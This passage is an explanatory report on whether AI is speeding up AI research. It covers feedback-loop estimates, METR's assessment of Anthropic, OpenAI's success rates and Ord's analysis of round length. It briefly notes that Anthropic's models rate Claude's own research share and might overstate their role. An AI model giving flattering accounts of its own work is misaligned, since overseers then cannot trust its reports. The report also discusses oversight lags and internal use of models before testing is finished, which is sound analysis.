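More capable AI also earns more money, which buys more chips and data. In this version, three channels add up: better algorithms, extra chips and data for training, and extra chips for research. If their strengths were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, no single channel could sustain an acceleration, but together they would total 1.1 and could sustain one. The training chips and data channel doesn't depend on algorithms, and could in principle be strong enough by itself.

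These numbers are illustrative, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the real ones. They expect the feedback loops through the wider economy to be slower than the loop through software. Money can buy more computing power only as fast as suppliers can deliver chips and electricity.

### Their finding that the loop is still too weak

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three terms:

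(returns to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The first term is r, and the product of the other two is m. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort gives an estimate of r. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The third term, estimated from the relationship between computing power and ECI scores, is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

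Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect by starting from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit to engineers. Over the next 16 ECI points, the benefit rose to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, which is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09) and makes m about 0.56. They think even 0.56 is too high, because staff probably overstate the benefit and because a gain in engineering produces a smaller gain in research as a whole.

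The result is less robust than it looks because the threshold depends on r, and published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The thresholds below keep the other numbers fixed.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | r | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
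| 3 times | 6 times (hypothetical) | 0.6 | 25% |

The figure of 3 covers only the first stage of training, while the other two estimates Cunningham and colleagues list cover the whole process of building a model. If the highest estimate is right, the required gain falls below the 9% they found, and the loop would already be strong enough. But the loop would be much too weak if research effort is growing faster than they assume. Their discussion gives a reason to suspect that it is, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

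They also suggest estimating the middle term from budgets. Older research implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort then depends on the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI. With r at 1, sustaining the acceleration would require about half of the budget at the high end of that range, and no share would be enough at the low end. No company has published its share.

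In a note METR published in July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think the gain per ECI point is rising. The last few points may have helped far more than the first, which an average over 16 points hides.

### Naam's gap of five to ten times

Naam wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (27 September 2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which corresponds to an r × m of only 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' central numbers give an r × m of about 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong.

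Much of this gap could come from different views of how much AI helps research today. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak is one in which AI multiplies research effort by a total of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 ECI points, instead of by 4. Naam did not use this conversion himself, but it shows that his figure doesn't require an extreme view of how useful AI is now. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and those may also be too high.

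Naam bases his scepticism partly on what AI does at OpenAI and Anthropic. Working without help, OpenAI's models completed research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes only 86% of the time. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks, but the company reported none that AI had completed autonomously.

These figures come from a loop that still includes people, so they are evidence about m today. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts after full automation, when m would be much higher and the outcome would depend mainly on r. Their forecast can therefore be right even if the present loop is as weak as Naam believes.

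Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks returns will still diminish because each gain will require more research than the last. He does not expect runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, reached a similar conclusion in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He expected a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

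Ideas get harder to find in every model in this dispute, including those in which progress explodes, so diminishing returns alone don't settle the question. With r at 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 78% more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the workforce doubles each time. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but ruling one out requires comparing how fast ideas get harder to find with how fast research effort grows.

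Doubling the number of AI researchers may also yield much less than twice the effort. A second article by Naam, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October), reviews experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. The agents often finished sooner, but their ability to solve harder problems soon levelled off. Naam argues that forecasts of an explosion assume far larger benefits from parallel work than anyone has observed. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI may quickly use up the easy improvements to an algorithm.

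The strength of this objection depends on what AI research mostly consists of. If progress comes from many modest improvements, a large group of fast automated researchers is what a company needs. Patel takes this view in a passage that Smith quotes, comparing AI research to mathematics, where AI has made a lot of progress through persistence and by connecting neighbouring fields. He estimates that one automated researcher could do 50 times as much work in a week as a person. But a million copies of a system that can't make conceptual breakthroughs may not help much if progress depends on those rare breakthroughs.

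### Which estimates came before METR's November report

All the estimates of the loop's strength in this dispute came before METR's report on Anthropic.

| Source | Date | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | r has a median of 1.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2026 | Each ECI point adds about 9% to research effort, and 15% would be enough |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | r has central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three research areas |
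| Naam | September 2026 | The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak |

Davidson has responded to the report, which changed his mind more about how soon full automation will come than about what will follow it. In the terms used here, he learned more about m than about r.

The report weakens one of Naam's September arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration. Its effect on Cunningham and colleagues' finding is less clear. Suppose AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project infers, and that software normally supplies half of that progress. Software progress would then be about 2.4 times as fast (1 + 0.7/0.5). If research effort rose by the same factor over 16 ECI points, the gain would be about 6% per point, well below the threshold. If most of the rise came within the latest six points, the gain would be about 16% per point, just above the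 threshold. Research effort may also have risen by more than 2.4 times, since extra researchers get in each other's way and progress therefore rises less than effort.

The report could even lower estimates of r. According to Hyperdimensional, some sceptics, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, questioned its rigour or noted that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing faster than its models' capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But if Anthropic sharply increased the number of chips it used for experiments and for running AI researchers, its extra progress came from a much larger research effort, and the return on that effort was lower.

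### Observations that would raise or lower r

Judging whether r is high requires comparing progress with the effort behind it. Faster progress alone is not enough evidence, because a company can also speed up by spending more.

| Observation | Effect on estimates of r |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency grows faster while research inputs grow at their old rate | Raises them |
| A company has to increase its research inputs faster to keep the same rate of progress | Lowers them |
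| Teams with many more AI researchers and no more chips make much faster progress | Raises them |
| Methods that work on small models often fail on the largest ones | Lowers them, if chips are fixed |
| AI keeps finding large improvements to the same training process month after month | Raises them |
| AI's improvements dry up after the first few months | Lowers them |

AI companies already have much of this information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. OpenAI's 100-fold figure is of little use without the starting share. That share can't have been above 1%, since it would otherwise exceed 100% now, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

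A company could test whether labour can replace computing power by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of each. The experiment would be cheaper if it varied AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey would work better if it asked about larger changes in labour. In the formula for research effort given earlier, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager could reliably tell these apart. With ten times the labour, output would rise to 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times its original level, a difference that managers might notice and an experiment could measure.

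## What has been measured inside AI companies

A few companies hold the records that would show how much AI speeds up AI research, and they publish little of them. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study many of its records, which METR called unprecedented access, and METR published its findings on 5 November. According to a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the work ran from 12 August to 29 October.

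### What METR could see

METR's list of the data, which Zvi reproduces, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, and staff's own estimates of how much AI helped them. METR also conducted about fifteen interviews. Anthropic ruled out particularly sensitive topics in advance and withheld data in a few cases.

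Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout the assessment. METR believed they knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. The two researchers collected data, carried out analysis and commented on METR's work, so METR's conclusions were independent but relied heavily on material from Anthropic's staff.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It had reasons to want to appear both safe and to be advancing quickly, so its commercial interest didn't clearly favor one impression over the other.

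METR's staff had not expected to find a large acceleration. They thought doubling the pace would take a remarkable increase in some input other than computing power, because AI research is getting harder and relies on ever more computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who publishes estimates of this kind, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

### A rate 1.9 times the earlier one

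Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its main measurement, METR estimated that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The measured speed-up depends partly on where the faster trend begins. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fitted its scores with two different starting points. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, the yearly rise in scores had grown from 15.5 points to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, released about two months before Mythos Preview, the rate had risen more than fourfold, but that estimate rested almost entirely on the jump to a single model.

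METR was able to use more models, including three unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies these as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. The lower estimate of 1.7 times excludes them and comes from Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. Six weeks before METR's report, the equivalent document for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

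METR's overall judgement of about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible, is separate from this measurement. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and some team members disagreed with it.

The measurement is an average over a year, while METR's judgement is about the pace at the end of that year. If Anthropic's pace had risen steadily from its old level and averaged 1.9 times that level, it would have reached 2.8 times by October 2026. METR's central judgement of about 2 times fits better with a pace that jumped early and then held steady, or with an index that overstates the improvement.

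### Reasons the index could mislead

METR gives reasons for doubt in both directions, according to uncutnews.ch. The AECI consists largely of tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than a model's ability to choose a good research question or notice a flawed plan.

Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal rate in that period would have been 25% higher, the ratio of recent to earlier progress would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. That would weaken the evidence that something new is speeding up the research. It matters less for predicting how capable Anthropic's models will be next year, because the present rate is the same either way.

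However, some of the growth rates METR examined had recently risen again, and AI may take over more research tasks and speed up progress further. The models' practical effects have also sometimes grown faster than the AECI. This could happen when a small fall in a system's error rate lets it finish long tasks that it used to fail.

### Why Epoch's public index looks steady

Epoch AI's index shows no comparable acceleration over the past year. Epoch found in September 2026 that the best score by any model had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress had sped up before then. In the April 2026 entry of *Our latest work*, Epoch attributed the acceleration on three of its four measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so most of it falls after that earlier acceleration.

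One possible explanation for the difference is that the public index leaves out Anthropic's newest models. But a constant delay between training and release can't explain the difference. If every model came out three months after training, the public index would show the same acceleration three months late, and by September 2026 that acceleration would have had most of a year to appear.

If the best internal models have gained 28 points a year since October 2025 and the best public models have gained 14, the internal lead would have grown by 14 points after a year. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher than GPT-5, which was released thirteen months earlier, in August 2025. Anthropic's Model 4 would therefore need to be almost as far ahead of public models as Astra is ahead of GPT-5, on top of any lead internal models already had in October 2025.

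Unreleased models seem to have played a smaller role in the speed-up. The estimated rate is 1.7 times the old rate without the newest models and 1.9 times with them, so they account for less than a quarter of the increase.

The two indexes also differ in that Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, while METR followed only Anthropic. Suppose the best public score rises 14 points a year, and a company that has always been 8 points behind catches up in a single year. That company gains 22 points that year, about 1.6 times its usual gain, although the best available AI is improving no faster than before. METR's estimate of the acceleration is lower when it includes all developers' models, as expected if catching up explains part of Anthropic's result.

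The scores are not directly comparable either, because Anthropic includes internal benchmarks in its index. Catching up, different benchmarks and unreleased models could together explain the whole difference, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects properly.

New releases should help explain METR's result. If Anthropic already has the best models, its gains can't come from catching up with a leader. So if it keeps improving those models at twice the old rate, Epoch's line will have to steepen soon after Anthropic releases them. If the line stays at about 14 points a year through several such releases, METR's result probably reflects something particular to Anthropic or its index.

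### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, but the evidence for that figure is much weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned the figure is very uncertain.

METR reached its view partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which would have been the most obvious one. Staff described large benefits from AI in interviews and surveys, and METR considers their accounts consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. Other possible causes remain, including more researchers, more chips for experiments, better data, or a new training method that people would have found without AI. METR saw information about several of these, but readers of the public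 report can't follow how it weighed them.

The timing complicates the guess. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. Suppose the pace was twice the old rate in both December 2025 and October 2026, but AI's share of the increase rose from 30% to 80%. The other causes would then have fallen from 70% of the increase to 20%. If they had kept their full strength, the total pace should have kept rising as AI's contribution grew. They could have weakened if, for example, a new method produced a burst of easy gains that researchers have since used up.

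Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He thinks AI makes the company's research faster but finds it hard to say how much faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, but concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

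### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the estimate a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is different from the whole company's.

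People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, even though they believed the tools had made them faster. Today's models are far better, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about the present. But the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust quick polls that ask people how much AI helps them.

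A twelvefold estimate can also mislead even when it is given honestly. An engineer might ask AI agents to run ten extra analyses that would have taken two weeks by hand. Without AI, the engineer would have skipped nine of them because they weren't worth the time. Counting the hours a person would have needed makes the gain look enormous, even though the extra analyses may improve the next model only a little.

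Even if every researcher did produce twelve times as much, progress would speed up by much less than twelve times, because experiments need chips. The table uses the formula for research effort from the discussion of whether AI labour can replace chips, with the number of chips fixed. The other assumptions are that software progress rises in proportion to research effort, and that software supplies half of all AI progress while growth in computing power supplies the other half at its usual pace.

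| True gain per researcher | Chips hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | Middle case (σ = 1) | Chips easy to replace (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 6 times | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.0x |
| 12 times | 1.4x | 2.2x | 3.0x |

A true twelvefold gain would make overall progress 1.4 to 3 times as fast, close to the range METR considers plausible. In the middle case, a rise in the gain from sixfold to twelvefold increases the pace by only about 30%. The gain reported in polls can therefore double within months without the pace of progress doubling. These estimates rest on simplified assumptions, which the close match with METR's range doesn't confirm.

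Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. AI can write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, and code is only part of research.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that the figure still implies a large benefit. He calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. For example, if each 1% increase in code raised a researcher's output by a third of 1%, eight times as much code would double that output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Others at METR disagree with his argument, which depends entirely on the assumption about quality.

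An outside estimate from earlier in the year was lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by spring. Better models explain some of the gap between 1.6 and 12, but much of it is probably because one estimate measures how much sooner an engineer finishes the same work and the other measures how productive people feel.

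### Anthropic's risk reports and its threshold

Anthropic assesses the danger of automated AI research in its own risk reports, which METR reviews. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions and how hard they are to answer accurately. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February case relied heavily on evidence that is not public, including internal tests and monitoring.

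The second report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes noticeably less conviction behind that rating, because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests, which could no longer measure further improvement.

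METR published its own assessment and its review of the August report on 5 November, according to the list in METR's *Updates*. It had seen both the public report and a private version. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." The report's July cut-off can't fully explain the understatement, because METR was describing an acceleration already under way.

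The difference between "significantly faster" and "twice as fast" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress." Based on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

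The available figures don't establish whether AI has reached the policy's threshold of making progress 2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's figure for AI's contribution is 1.7 times. But METR compared October 2026 with a period when Anthropic's staff already used AI, while the policy refers to progress without AI. If AI had already made progress 1.2 times as fast during the earlier period, its total effect would now be about 2.04 times (1.7 × 1.2), just over the threshold. If the early effect was 1.1 times, the total would be about 1.9. METR's trial from early 2025 is a reason to favour 1.1, but nobody has measured the early effect accurately enough to choose between the two.

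ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement in which McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. The starting period the company chooses and its estimate of AI's share will probably determine where it stands.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how far it has automated its research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share, and a model might rate its own role too generously, or rate it differently after an update.

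The index doubled nearly five times in six months and can double fewer than two more times before it reaches 100%, so it can't keep growing at that rate for long, however AI develops. A rise in the index also doesn't translate directly into faster work. If Claude leads the tasks that are easiest to hand over, people may still do the slowest and most important ones, and the overall pace will depend on those tasks.

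### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI argued in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside laboratories. It announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that same weekend for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

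A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported AI success rates on research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results differed greatly by type of work, so an average can hide both tasks that AI does reliably and tasks that it almost always fails.

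These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's success curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon would have doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's trend since 2019 (every seven months) but slower than its trend since 2024 (every 89 days). The October horizon is also much shorter than METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam found a similar gap between benchmarks and companies' own work.

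Figures from two dates are enough to calculate a growth rate but not to show whether growth is speeding up. OpenAI's figures also measure what its models can do, not how much faster the company improves its models as a result. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so there is no equivalent outside estimate of OpenAI's pace.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and say where they depended on the removed material, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

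McCandlish accepted that the decision made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable for a new training method but harder to apply to a number such as the share of the research budget that Anthropic spends on running AI, although even that could help a competitor decide how to spend its own money.

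Zvi thinks METR is implying that the part of the report the public can't see contains a stronger case. But METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Readers might therefore disagree as much as they do now even if they had the full report.

The finding about bottlenecks is the hardest to judge. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident in its present view. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

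| Claim | Where it comes from | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI scores rise 1.9 times as fast as before | Measurement | The scores of released models, but not of unreleased ones |
| Its pace on well-specified tasks has about doubled | METR's judgement | Whether later releases improve at that rate |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | METR's guess | Very little |
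| No significant bottleneck for twelve months | METR's judgement, with low confidence | The outcome, by late 2027 |
| Staff are twelve times as productive | Informal polls | Nothing directly |
| Claude leads 26% of research and development | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's models succeed more often on long tasks | OpenAI's tests | Similar public benchmarks, but not the same tasks |

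Researchers can look for signs of acceleration in public records instead. METR's *Notes* describes two attempts. In one, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush studied records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. In the other, METR separated the contributions of people from those of AI agents in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. However, a company that finds a better way to train its largest models has good reason to keep it out of public records.

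Outsiders could therefore inspect more closely only if the companies agreed or were legally compelled to allow it. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, separate from METR's assessment. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the evidence without giving it to the company's competitors.

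## How long one round of improvement takes

Even if AI did all of a company's research, each better system would still take time to build. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University uses the term "generation time" for the time needed to complete one cycle in which an AI system helps to produce a better one. He thinks earlier work has neglected generation time, although it largely determines whether a transition could happen in days or would take months.

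If each round of improvement doubles what a system can do, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten rounds. Those rounds would have to average nine days each to finish in three months, or 17 hours to finish in a week.

### The steps in one round

In each round, researchers or AI systems propose a change, write the code for it and run experiments to see whether it works. They then train a new system that includes the change, test that system and use it in the next round. Companies seldom publish how long these steps take, and Ord suggests requiring them to report it. The details that Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) may well include the length of its training runs.

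| Step | Best published duration | Can more or faster AI labour shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a change | Up to eight hours for an AI agent in one test of research skills | Yes, by a lot |
| Running experiments | No typical figure | Partly, by choosing better experiments |
| Training | Three months or more for some runs, according to Chan and colleagues | Only by making later runs more efficient |
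| Testing | Eleven weeks for METR's study of Anthropic, which covered far more than one model | Running tests, yes; designing them, not yet |
| Putting the system to work | Almost immediate inside the company, according to Chan and colleagues | Only where people still review the work |

At 100 tokens a second, a model would write the 500,000 tokens of a run in the research-skills test in less than an hour and a half, so a long run may consist mostly of waiting for code to finish. Human work also takes some of the time. Anthropic says Claude writes much of the company's code while engineers direct and review the work.

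Adding AI researchers can't make a three-day experiment finish sooner on the same chips, though they can choose smaller experiments. With enough chips, they could run ten three-day experiments at once instead of spending a month running them one after another, but they would have to design all ten before seeing any results.

Training is the hardest step to shorten. A company can use a gain in efficiency to train an equally good model sooner, or to train a better one in the same time. Cutting a 90-day run to one day on the same chips requires a 90-fold gain, and the new model is only as good as the old one. If efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a 90-fold gain takes about four years, or five months at ten times that pace.

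Tests get longer as systems take on longer tasks, but AI's speed offsets much of the added time. A system that works ten times as fast as a person can finish a month's work (167 hours) in 17 hours, and a company can run many such tests at once. Designing the tests and interpreting the results are harder to speed up, and models have so far failed at the design. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A company in a hurry could use a new model internally before testing is finished, since the improvement loop doesn't depend on a public release.

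Suppose a round takes 180 days: 30 for proposing changes, 30 for experiments, 90 for training, 20 for testing and 10 for putting the system to work. AI then makes the first step 100 times faster, halves the time for experiments and testing, and cuts the last step to two days. The round still takes about 117 days. These figures are invented, but any round that includes a three-month training run must take at least three months.

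### How often Anthropic finishes a model

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training in July 2026 (Model 2), August–September (Model 3) and September–October (Model 4). The average gap between them was therefore between two weeks and two months.

These gaps don't show that a whole round takes only a month or two, because a company can train several models at once. If each model takes six months and the company starts a new one every month, it will finish one every month. But if a finished model helps design a new one, the results of that help will take at least six more months to appear in a finished system. Some of Anthropic's three models may also be updates of the same underlying model, which would need less training than a new one.

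The Indian Express adds that Anthropic had built all three over the previous six months. If that period covers all the work on them, each new model took at most about half a year.

A single round can also bring a large gain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months of normal progress in two months. The estimate depends on one model, and Anthropic probably began work on that model before releasing the previous one. But a company that kept up that rate would make four years of normal progress in one year without shortening its rounds.

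### Why growth to infinity needs ever shorter rounds

Ord's main result concerns growth towards a vertical asymptote, in which capability would pass every finite level before a particular date. Many economic models treat AI progress as continuous and use the formula

dA/dt = k · A^q

where A is capability and k and q are constants. In this formula, all growth faster than exponential (q above 1) leads to an asymptote. Ord instead treats progress as a series of separate rounds, where T_n is the length of round n and A_n is the capability at the end of it. He proves that there is an asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

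1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time.
2. A_n grows without limit, so the gains don't shrink so fast that capability levels off.

If every round of improvement takes the same time, capability stays finite on every date, however large the gain per round. For example, if capability starts at 2 and is squared every three months, it reaches 65,536 after a year and keeps growing faster, but it never becomes infinite. Suppose instead that capability rises by only one unit per round, but each round takes half as long as the last. If the first round takes three months, capability passes every finite level by month six.

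The next table assumes that capability doubles in every round and that the first round takes three months.

| Length of later rounds | Rounds completed in a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Always three months | 4 | 16x |
| Half the previous round, but at least six weeks | 7 | 128x |
| Half the previous round, but at least two weeks | 17 | about 131,000x |
| Half the previous round, with no minimum | infinitely many by month six | no finite value |

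If rounds have no minimum length, they take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months in total. With a minimum of two weeks, they take 13, 6.5 and 3.25 weeks, then two weeks each. Capability at month six is then 16 times its starting level instead of infinite, and it keeps doubling every two weeks. Growth of 131,000 times in a year would still be extraordinary, but it requires each of seventeen rounds in a row to double capability.

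Even if infinitely many rounds take a finite total time, that time can be long. If round n takes 3/n months, the total is infinite. If it takes 3/n^1.01 months, the rounds shrink only slightly faster, but the total is finite, with an asymptote after about 25 years. Ord warns that measurements of AI are far too rough to tell such cases apart.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without an asymptote. In Ord's example, a system's monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on. After a year, the system would be about 310 times as capable, compared with about three times at a steady 10%, but its capability would never become infinite. He considers this kind of growth much more likely than growth towards an asymptote, because companies probably can't shorten their rounds without limit.

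A shrinking doubling time doesn't show that rounds are getting shorter, because each round may instead be bringing more doublings. If one three-month round brings one doubling and a later three-month round brings three, the doubling time falls from three months to one. METR's time horizons could double faster for either reason.

Some measures could reach infinity without AI becoming superintelligent. A system that never failed at the kinds of tasks METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn new skills on the job.

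Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI took over more of the research, continue at a faster but steady exponential rate once rounds couldn't get any shorter, and later level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### How delay can hide an acceleration

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of the loop from the time it takes. He measures its strength by

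R_AI = χa / σ

Here a is how much an increase in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after review, testing and training, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The threshold is 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Small gains compound from round to round above that threshold and fade below it.

The delay, τ, does not appear in the formula, so long rounds can't stop the loop from passing its threshold, but they do limit how fast gains compound afterwards. However much research a company does, an extra gain can multiply by at most R_AI during each delay, which is a growth rate of at most ln(R_AI)/τ.

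| R_AI | Shortest time for an extra gain to double, with a six-month delay | One-month delay | One-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.6 years | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 7 weeks | 12 days |
| 2 | 6 months | 1 month | 1 week |
| 4 | 3 months | 2 weeks | 3.5 days |

A loop just above its threshold can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. With R_AI at 1.1 and a six-month delay, an extra gain takes at least 3.6 years to double, and ordinary differences between models could easily hide it.

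The threshold may not be visible in any one company's records either. Suppose two companies each have an R_AI of 0.8, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R_AI of 1.1.

People outside a company learn about its progress even later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. Crossing such a threshold does not mean that R_AI is above 1, but outsiders would probably learn just as late if R_AI did rise above 1.

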